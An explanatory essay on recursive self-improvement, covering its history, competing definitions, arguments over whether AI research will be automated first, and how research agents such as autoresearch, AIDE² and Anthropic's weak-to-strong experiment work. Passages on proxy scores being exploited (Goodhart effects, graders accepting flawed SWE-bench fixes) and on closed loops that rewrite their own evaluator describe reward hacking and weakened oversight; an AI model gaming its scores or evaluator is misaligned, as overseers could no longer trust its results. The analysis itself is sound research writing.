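# Recursive self-improvement: whether AI can automate AI research, and what would follow

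## What recursive self-improvement means and how AI research is done

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems develop their own successors, and those successors then do the same. In its full form, no human helps. AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and check results when building better models, but people in the field disagree about how far this can go. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject. Among participants with strong views, some expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while others expected slower progress and an early plateau. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see today's practice as the start of a feedback loop, while others compare it to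 the switch from machine code to modern programming languages. They warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because each side starts from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### From Turing to Good

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 Alan Turing described how computers might learn and improve, and concluded that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, also cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who reasoned in 1949 that an automaton above a critical level of complexity could build others more complex than itself, and that the process could become explosive. It also cites the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one.

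The most cited version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

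Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. That was a guess, and the argument has other weaknesses. Good's definition supports only one step, from the first ultraintelligent machine to a better one. It doesn't determine how large later steps would be or how quickly they would follow, and Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even the repetition of the step is only implicit in Good's text.

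Good's starting point is also very demanding, because it assumes a machine that beats everyone at everything. A machine that programs well but is mediocre at choosing experiments can still help with AI research, and that is closer to what companies have had to work with. Good foresaw an interim period of this kind, in which people and machines would do the best intellectual work in very close partnership.

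### Four things under one name

Ord traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in 2001. Ord applies it to projects ranging from those in which humans do almost all the work to those in which AI does all of it. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that the company is "not there yet". In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that it was apparently "RSI day" at OpenAI, and that the term seemed to be the company's new AGI (artificial general intelligence, the older slogan for human-level AI). The term is used for at least four different things, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one for evidence of another.

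In the most modest form of self-improvement, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network behaves, don't change, so the next conversation starts from the same place. This works well when something outside the model can expose a mistake, such as a program that crashes. Without such a signal, the model tends to keep revising without making progress. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which models from three providers went through ten rounds of unaided self-criticism. The informational change from round to round fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round restored progress. A model can revise its answers this way for millions of users without contributing to AI research.

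AI research automation means using AI systems to design, build, test and improve AI. Google's AlphaEvolve is the clearest early case. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic scorer ranks the results, and the next round starts from the better versions. AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in neural networks, and better ways to schedule work in Google's data centres. Google used these improvements directly in AI development.

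A system called A-Evolve-Training automated more of the research process. For several weeks, it ran the whole later stage of training for a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched runs, read the scores and decided what to keep. The result placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the top human entry. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score had diverged from the external one, and it began to count record highs on the internal score against a candidate. Chen and colleagues consider it the closest published system to a closed loop. People had still specified the objective and the space of options, so it is an example of automated research, not full recursive self-improvement.

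The full form would require AI to do everything, including choosing what to try next, and to produce a successor that can do the same. Even that would not necessarily lead to an explosion. If each generation's gain is half the previous one's, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. Ord's definition explicitly includes such cases, in which recursive self-improvement fizzles out or only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor.

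An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress that feeds on itself because each generation of AI is better at research than the last. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that an explosion could start well before AI research is fully automated, since AI would already be giving researchers substantial help. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, people continue to choose research directions and judge results indefinitely while efficiency gains compound. Doubt that AI will ever pick good research problems is therefore a strong argument against full recursive self-improvement but a much weaker one against rapid acceleration.

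### What improves, and who checks

Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them along two axes, which make it easier to classify a given system.

One axis is what the system improves. The largest group, 393 papers, concerns behaviour in deployment: revised answers, but also changes to the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn a bare model into an agent. Another 340 papers deal with training, where a model generates data or rewards that alter its own weights, so that the gain persists. In 318 the thing that improves is the evaluator, the test or judge that defines "better". Only 139 concern the research process itself. (The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.)

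The other axis is how far the loop runs without people. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite drives the improvement, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers describe systems with a human on the loop, and closed loops are rare in all four groups. According to the survey, the most consequential kind of closed loop would be one in which a system rewrites its own evaluator.

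Chen and colleagues base their main distinction on that last case. They call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator "bounded self-refinement", and reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external standard. This differs from Anthropic's definition, which a system would meet if it built successor after successor without any human, even if it always used the same external test. That system would arguably still be bounded in the survey's sense.

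*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) covers 45 self-improving systems, 69% of which measure their progress against a target a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program. Such a system improves itself, but it isn't recursive in any strong sense because its method of improving stays the same.

These counts give a rough, incomplete picture of the field. A single annotator classified the 1,250 papers, and search choices affected the proportions. Companies publish only some of their work, so the most advanced systems are probably missing from the sample.

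### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Building one begins with *pretraining*. Engineers gather and clean an enormous body of text, and a neural network repeatedly predicts what comes next in it. After each batch, an algorithm compares the predictions with the actual text and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. *Understanding AI*, an online introduction, describes the result as large chunks of internet text compressed into adjustable knobs. A pretrained model encodes a great deal of knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant or an agent.

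*Reinforcement learning* comes next and is the main part of what companies call post-training. The model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training adjusts the weights to favour the behaviour that scored well. The scores may come from software tests, a checker for mathematical answers or another language model. With STaR, a simple related method, a model can supply its own training material. It writes out its reasoning on many problems, the developers keep the attempts that reached the right answer, and the model trains on those.

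*Evaluation* runs alongside both stages. Developers test versions of the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to find out whether a change helped and whether a model is ready for release. A faulty measure is harmful because training will exploit its flaws. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that when a model is optimised hard enough against a learned reward model, which is only a proxy for quality, its true quality peaks and then falls.

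In practice, the stages overlap, and a company tries many ideas at small scale before it commits to a large training run. Most of the details are secret. Large developers regularly published their methods until around GPT-4 and then stopped, according to the AI software company Arize, which is why a 109-page Microsoft report on the training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model drew so much attention.

AI research depends on four inputs: compute, data, algorithms and labour. Compute is the most visible. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* (2026) that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and the infrastructure around it between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies use compute to serve customers, to carry out final training runs and to try out ideas. The compute used to try out ideas, called experiment compute, matters most for research.

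Automation affects these inputs unevenly. It adds labour directly, and it can improve algorithms, as AlphaEvolve did. It can also add data. One participant in the Georgetown workshop, an employee of a frontier company, had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with a scorer attached), far more than one person could have built alone. Chips still have to be made in factories. Once AI does the research, the inputs also depend on each other. In the models Ord discusses, the amount of AI labour equals research compute multiplied by software efficiency. A more efficient algorithm then yields more researchers from the same chips, and those researchers can look for the next algorithm. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends partly on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

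### The work itself, in six phases

Estimating how much of AI research a machine can do requires a list of what AI researchers do. O\*NET, the standard American database of occupations, covers about 1,000 jobs but describes their tasks too broadly for this purpose. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything they do.

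Toner and colleagues divide the work by job title. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and allocate compute, while research engineers write the code, keep experiments running and fix what breaks. Epoch AI, which had interviewed AI researchers about their daily work for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, published a more detailed list in June 2026, with over sixty tasks in six phases. In the table below, the examples for designing and analysing come from Toner and colleagues, and the others come from Epoch AI.

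| Phase | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choose whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe |
| Design | Design a benchmark for a capability the team wants to measure |
| Build | Write the code for an experiment |
| Run | Watch a training run, catch a fault and restore the run to health |
| Analyse | Interpret an unexpected result |
| Communicate | Write a memo that summarises the key takeaways |

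The full list is more detailed than the table. "Run", for instance, also includes keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping the customer-facing service stable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It made finer divisions where a task calls for research judgement, because people disagree most about that. Research judgement is the skill of choosing problems and experiments and of knowing which results to trust.

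Epoch AI used its own judgement to rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. A 3 means the AI does large chunks under close direction, and a 4 means it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. An average across the list would also be hard to interpret, since nobody knows which tasks have to be automated before progress speeds up sharply. Some tasks may disappear, since AI systems doing research might share information in other ways and never need to write the memo. If future systems advance by routes unlike today's human research, a list drawn from human work would miss those routes.

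## Why AI research might be automated before other professions

*AI development as the first fully-automated job*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI development will be automated before other jobs. Its writer used to hold the more obvious view that it would be last, because a machine that can do AI development can also work out how to do everything else. Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) makes the most detailed case that AI development will be first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from public benchmarks and products that AI can already do large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. He is less sure how much of the research itself AI can take over, but he puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

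The general argument has five premises, and some are much stronger than others.

### 1. The work is digital

AI researchers work on computers and produce code, data, trained models and memos, so a model can take part without robotics. Many of their tasks are also short. Clark points out that cleaning data or launching an experiment might take a person a few hours, and models can already handle tasks of that length. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball adds that much of the rest is software engineering.

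AI research is done mostly on computers. This is a reason to expect it to be automated before nursing or laboratory biology, but not before bookkeeping, which is also done on computers. Some of a research team's work is digital only in the sense that people do it by email, such as deciding whose experiments run when compute is short. Ball describes this as a matter of bureaucracy and office politics, and thinks it is much harder to automate than coding.

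### 2. Machines can score many of the results

AI models benefit in two ways from work that a program can check. Developers can use the check as a reward in training, and the trained model can use it while working by writing tests, running its solution against them, fixing what fails and repeating the process. Mistakes matter less when the next test will expose them. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives this explanation for models' success on very large software projects. In March 2026, Redwood estimated that public models could, about half the time, complete easily checked projects that would take a person between a month and several years.

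But Redwood also thinks that not much of today's AI research is this easy to check. A model can write a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, because it can compare the output with that of a slow version known to be correct. It can also build internal tools or test prompts against a cheap benchmark. But checking an optimisation to a full-scale training run takes expensive experiments, and most machine learning research is either expensive to evaluate or needs judgement to set up and interpret. Redwood isn't sure whether even building reinforcement learning environments is easy to check, since flawed ones are hard to spot. It guesses that very strong performance on easily checked tasks alone would speed companies up moderately, until something else held them back.

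Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likewise expect AI to help more with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run efficiently, than with designing new architectures. They add that such gains can run out, so the result may be a temporary "growth spurt". For example, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already 50% efficient, improving it can at most double its efficiency.

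Automatic scores can also mislead. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the submissions that the automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs.

### 3. Developers know the job and hold the data

A company that wants to automate AI research already employs experts in it, but to automate legal work it would have to learn from lawyers what good legal work is. Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman's *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* (2025) develops this point. In an introductory note, the host of the blog that published the essay traces the idea to a dinner guest, who remarked that AI companies know their own employees' jobs best.

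The LessWrong post explains this in terms of data. Current methods need many examples. In most professions, those examples would arrive slowly even if an AI collected them automatically, and collecting them may require help from people who fear for their jobs and have good reason to stall. According to the post, AI developers accept the risk to their own skills and automate whatever they can, putting the most effort into the field they know best. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 essay by Daniel Paleka, describes a direct way to automate AI research. Much of a researcher's work is typing, so a company can record what its researchers do and train models to imitate them.

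Another advantage of code, Reed argues, is that the internet holds the work itself. For most other kinds of work it holds only descriptions and advice, so a model can write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion without being much good at playing it. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, referring to the site where programmers share code and to a round of start-up funding. A small piece of evidence comes from a founder whom Stinebrickner-Kauffman interviewed, who was building apps for a niche platform with little public code. AI tools wrote poor code for it.

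But code records much more about what researchers built than about why they chose to build it. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the data fall short even for ordinary programming, and compares the situation to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980. Practice environments were too crude, and nobody had a good automatic way to grade whether an agent's code would be easy to maintain or whether the agent had understood a customer's vague request. Research ideas are even harder to grade because, as Paleka notes, the evidence that an idea was good may arrive long after somebody had it, so a company that records everything its researchers type may still not know which decisions to reward.

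The data argument also depends on models continuing to need so many examples. If they learned a job from a handful of demonstrations, as people sometimes do, other professions would lose most of this protection.

### 4. Most advances are incremental

Clark's case depends most on this premise. In his account, AI advances mainly through a loop in which researchers scale up part of a working system, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale it again. He calls this "meat and potatoes" work. Occasionally, a new idea changes the field, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Anthropic says that such ideas come years apart and that Claude already excels at the work in between. Both texts quote Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and Anthropic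 adds that AI is automating more and more of the perspiration. Given Clark's position at Anthropic and the shared examples, the two texts make the same argument and are not independent support for it.

This view has some independent support from Ball, who describes AI research as mostly a grinding search for small gains in architecture, data and tooling. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that these gains together make a company's use of compute about four times as efficient each year.

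But a large share of the work is not the same as a large share of the delay. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, makes the difference plain. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If we take Edison's remark literally, *p* is 0.99, and AI that did that part of the work a hundred times faster would make research as a whole about 50 times faster. The overall speedup would be about 9 times if *p* were 0.9, and just under 2 times if it were 0.5. The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured well, and Edison's remark is not a measurement of it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), from AI as Normal Technology, studies two cases in which agents lacked the judgement for open-ended research, and invokes the same law.

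Incremental changes also differ in quality. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes the changes agents made in autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. They adjusted the constants of a standard training algorithm, added a multiplier and changed the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a run's starting conditions. Karpathy called the adjustments real but not ground-breaking. People make changes like these too, but any gain from a different random seed is luck and doesn't carry over to the next model.

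In May 2026 Clark judged that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas. The first signs of creativity had appeared in mathematics and computer science, which he thought might be unusually well suited to AI. Replying to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, he again called the evidence on paradigm-shifting insights thin, but argued that better engineering alone would produce faster companies that need less labour. Anthropic is more hopeful and suggests that models may acquire research judgement in time, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny.

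Redwood's experience of automating its own safety projects is less encouraging. The agents' judgement was the biggest obstacle, and it was improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities. It seemed that agents were at least several years from matching the best human experts at getting results from expensive experiments. But Redwood also believes a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so agents that worked as very fast engineers with mediocre judgement would help a great deal. This seems the fairest version of the premise, though people would still need to supply the ideas.

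### 5. A company gains more from its own research than from most markets

An AI company that automates AI research can improve every later model, including models that automate other work such as bookkeeping. Paleka therefore thinks that, to a first approximation, companies have no reason to automate anything else yet, except to raise or earn money. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued that money spent on automating one narrow task could have gone towards 100,000 artificial researchers, who could then automate 100,000 tasks. Companies also face competitive pressure because the first to succeed stands to gain a decisive advantage, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes.

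High pay is another reason AI research might be automated early. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first capable agents may be expensive to run, in which case companies would use them to replace the highest-paid people. AI companies have offered top staff packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

The companies' stated plans fit this premise. Clark cites OpenAI's goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, that had raised $500 million to automate AI research. But these plans and investments are evidence of what companies want, not of what they can do. Paleka's exception is also large, because compute costs billions and selling AI for ordinary office work helps pay for it.

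### The case for broad automation first

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the main opposing argument, that research is neither the easiest job to automate nor the most valuable.

Erdil and Barnett doubt that research is especially easy to automate, because it takes more than reasoning. They judged that abstract reasoning alone, including writing and coding, would suffice for six of the 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists, but only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and found that much of the work needs physical presence or skilled use of a computer over many steps. To take over research completely, an AI would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with colleagues, interpret images as well as text, and keep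 a complicated project on course for a long time. An AI with those abilities could do most other jobs too, and Erdil and Barnett expect it to have taken over many of the more routine ones already.

On value, they start from American growth between 1988 and 2022, when output per hour of labour rose by about 1.9% a year. Private research contributed around 0.2 percentage points of that, and private and public research together contributed about 0.4, or a fifth. Capital investment accounted for around half of the growth. They also compare elasticities, meaning the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. The elasticity for labour is about 0.6, probably five times that for research. Even if research caused all the productivity growth that capital and labour don't explain, which they don't believe, its elasticity would be about 0.3. The United States also spends about 20 times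 as much on labour in general as on research labour. Finally, a firm captures only part of the benefit of its own research, which weakens its reason to use AI for research.

They add an objection specific to AI. Automated researchers would still need experiments, and a shortage of compute might stop the feedback loop early.

In what Erdil and Barnett call a "general automation explosion", growing compute gradually widens the range of tasks AI can do, and businesses use it across the economy. Waves of automation displace workers and change public opinion, perhaps over several years or decades. AI masters the messy parts of research only after this, and even then it speeds up science mostly by doing other things, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need.

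### How well it stands up

Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI research because they handle toxic materials and operate spectrometers, which AI researchers don't do. The claim about agency, coordination and long projects is still a serious objection, since an AI that could run a six-month research project among colleagues could probably run many other office projects as well.

The main reply is that different jobs tolerate different failures. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* calls science a "strong-link problem", in which the best ideas matter most and bad ones do limited harm. An agent that is occasionally brilliant but often wrong could be useful in AI research long before anyone would trust it with surgery. This argument is weaker for very large training runs, where one bad decision can waste a great deal of compute. Exceptional ability also matters more in research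 than in most jobs, and few rules require a human to do the work. The post still considers it more likely than not that targeted automation of AI research will matter most, but says that the Epoch authors know the subject better and deserve some deference.

The growth figures are weaker evidence about what will be automated first than they seem. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the essay's authors restated its thesis as the claim that automating research alone would raise economic output by significantly less than automating labour broadly. Even if that is true, it would still be reasonable to expect AI companies to automate their own research first, because they don't choose projects by their effect on national output. Governments may not either. The forum post argues that automating research on AI, chips and weapons would add more to a country's power than broad automation, even if it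 added less to growth. Companies have less reason to automate research if they capture only part of the benefit, but this probably applies less to AI companies than to most, since they can use a more efficient algorithm in their own next model.

Businesses also may not be quick to automate the jobs that AI can do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from many occupations, while the economic effects remained muted. If other businesses are slow to adopt AI, AI companies could automate their own work first, even though the same models could do many other jobs.

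Those who expect AI research to be automated first disagree about what would follow. Clark expects large productivity gains wherever AI is used, with delays where digital work meets the physical world. Paleka expects steady progress in AI research, because companies are always working on it, and a more abrupt change for teachers and novelists once companies turn to their work. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that other abilities would follow quickly, because the data for most jobs will exist only after businesses have started using AI in them.

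### Sped up first, or automated first?

Much of this dispute comes from confusing the claim that AI speeds up a job with the claim that AI automates it. AI speeds up a job when it helps people get more done, and automates the job when it can do the work without them. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI research automatable when an AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers. They note that companies might still employ people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption.

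Software engineering survived as a profession after compilers, the programs that turn readable code into machine instructions, took over nearly all the writing of machine code. Erdil and colleagues therefore predict that it may be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" white-collar jobs that AI automates. They expect AI to take over coding early, while people keep planning, coordination and responsibility for the result until AI can do nearly everything a person does at a computer. They have a stake in the matter because their company, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI developers and aims eventually to automate all valuable work, starting with software engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, doubt that AI will ever take over the rest of the job.

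AI research could easily follow the same pattern. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Easily checked results, plentiful code and incremental progress are all good reasons to expect AI to speed up AI research before most other work. They are weaker reasons to expect AI research to be fully automated first, because full automation depends on the hardest task in a job, and the hardest task in bookkeeping may well be easier than choosing the next experiment. The hard tasks also become more important as AI takes over the others. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) says these tasks may slow progress because they make up a growing share of researchers' workloads.

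## How AI agents carry out a research project

A research agent is an AI model with tools that let it write code, run experiments and act on the results over many steps. Most published agents work by trial and error. They change a program, test the change and use the result to decide what to try next, often hundreds of times with nobody watching. One turn of the loop usually goes like this:

1. The agent proposes a change after reading the current code and the results of earlier attempts.
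2. It writes the code for the change and repairs it if the program crashes.
3. It runs the experiment within a fixed limit on time or money.
4. A scorer turns the outcome into a number, such as how well a newly trained model predicts text it has not seen.
5. If the number improves, the change stays. Otherwise the agent discards it.
6. The agent records the attempt, failures included, so that later proposals can draw on it.
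7. It starts again, usually from the best version so far.

Scoring takes the place of mathematical proof, a much stricter test. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, could rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. The Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"), calls this almost impossible in real engineering, so today's systems make the change and measure what happens. Measurements can mislead in ways that proofs can't, and many of the loop's failures start with a misleading measurement.

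### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, released in March 2026, is a very simple version of the loop. It has three files that matter. The first prepares the data and contains the scoring code, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains the model and its training code, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions that a person writes in plain English.

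Every experiment trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one graphics chip. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, and a model that predicts better needs fewer. The score doesn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), so the agent can compare quite different designs. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

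Garry's List reproduces a chart of an early run in which the agent tried 83 changes and kept 15. The first change it kept halved the batch, the amount of text a model processes before it adjusts its weights, from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. The model could then make more adjustments in its five minutes. The smaller batch may not help outside a five-minute run. According to the *Leaderboard* of nanochat, a related Karpathy project, Karpathy had found a month earlier that a larger model trained better when he doubled the batch to about a million tokens.

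In the run that made autoresearch famous, an agent spent two days working on a 12-layer model. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied the changes to a 24-layer model, the time eight chips took to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. Some of the changes corrected his oversights. The AI Corner mentions a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention too diffuse, and a part of the network where he had forgotten to apply regularisation, a standard guard against overfitting.

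Noise makes gains of this size hard to establish from a single run. When Karpathy ran the code for the previous record seven times, the benchmark scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three fell below the GPT-2 score they were supposed to beat. For the new record he averaged five runs, which cleared the threshold comfortably, and also checked the prediction error. The 11% gain is therefore fairly secure.

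People had made a larger gain less than a week before. Karpathy switched to a training dataset that another contributor had found, and training time fell 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, according to nanochat's published table. An agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made that change, because the data is in the file it is not allowed to edit.

Some critics said that Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that large companies have used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. Most of the changes in the chart of 83 experiments are settings that a conventional search could also have tuned, which supports the critics. A language model has a clearer advantage when an experiment fails. Wen, Qiu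 and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a search guided only by scores may abandon a line of work because one run became unstable. An agent can read the log, correct the setting and rerun the experiment.

As Kahn points out, the agent was tuning a different and much smaller model. By the 700th experiment, the agent had a longer record of what had worked but was otherwise unchanged.

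### Where the improvements go

Whether an improvement helps with later research depends on where the system stores it. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 lists five places: training data, model weights, the agent's own code, computing infrastructure and the research process.

Data and weights often change together. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026), a model designs small teams of agents with different roles, tries them on a task and grades the results itself. The model then trains on the records of that work. After two cycles, a 27-billion-parameter model performed 1.2 to 1.6 times better per token of output on four open-ended benchmarks.

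Other systems rewrite the harness around the model without changing its weights. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) describes an automated search that ended with four changes to a coding agent's harness, including new ways to compress its working notes and delegate reading. On 51 tasks, the new agent did about as well as the original while processing 45% to 49% fewer tokens. AlphaEvolve improved infrastructure through better scheduling in Google's data centres.

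The research process includes the instructions agents follow and how they divide the work. In autoresearch, a person describes this process in a page of instructions. Karpathy suggests revising the page over time to find the version that produces the fastest progress, and adding more agents.

Not all of these improvements help with the next round of research. A slightly better 12-layer model didn't help Karpathy's agent do further research. More efficient data centres help a little with every later experiment. A change to the agent's own code affects the next attempt. Two of the best-known self-improving systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², make such changes.

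### Larger loops

| System | What it changes | What scores the change |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, such as a method for multiplying matrices | An automatic test for each problem |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | Performance on real software repairs |
| The AI Scientist | Ideas, experiments and the papers that report them | Automated peer review |
| AIDE² | The code of a research agent | Hidden scores on AI research tasks |

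Autoresearch builds only on its latest success, so it can get stuck when every small change makes things worse. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, so a mediocre agent can still become the ancestor of a good one. Sakana AI, the Japanese company that developed it with the University of British Columbia, reports that the system's score on SWE-bench more than doubled, rising by 30 percentage points.

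The AI Scientist, also from Sakana AI, covers much more of a research project. It generates an idea, runs the experiments, writes a full paper and reviews it. *Nature* published the work in March 2026. Its results are much harder to score. A training run produces an error rate within minutes, but someone has to judge whether a paper's idea was worth pursuing, and such judgements can be unreliable. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI-generated ideas looked more novel than those of human experts, but lost some of that advantage once researchers carried them out.

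Srikanth and colleagues work at Weco, the start-up that announced AIDE² in July 2026. Their system has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve some code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system tests the new version on the whole set of tasks. Its grade is an average:

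g(*a*) = (1/*T*) × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ)

Here *a* is the research agent, *T* is the number of tasks, and each *r* is the score of the agent's chosen solution to one task, measured on data the agent has never seen. While it works, the agent sees only a separate public score. AIDE² keeps a rewrite of the agent only if its hidden score beats the best so far. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite can't win just by having a larger one.

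AIDE² ran for eight days without human intervention and tried 99 rewrites, of which it accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent, which took about two years of human work. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the original set. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites but also produced gains.

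The agent AIDE² started with always built on its highest-scoring solution, whereas the final agent divided its effort among five search strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites. It also read a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark.

Comparing AIDE²'s eight days with two years of human work overstates AIDE²'s advantage, because its result also drew on that human work. AIDE² started with a simplified version of an agent that people had designed, and the production agent wrote the rewrites in the outer loop. Still, AIDE² found improvements that Weco's engineers had not, using models whose weights stayed the same throughout.

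### A weak teacher and a strong student

In its April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave agents the more open-ended problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People may face the same difficulty if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with four billion as the student. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

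The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score here is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, chose its own experiments and shared findings with the others on a forum. The agents were less effective when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they then started full training runs before testing the assumption behind an idea.

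For example, one of the agents' methods achieved a PGR of 0.78. It puts each question to the strong model in several wordings, with the two replies in both orders, to measure which reply the model prefers and how consistently. It then estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and combines the teacher's label with the strong model's preference to produce a corrected label. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its predictions help correct them again.

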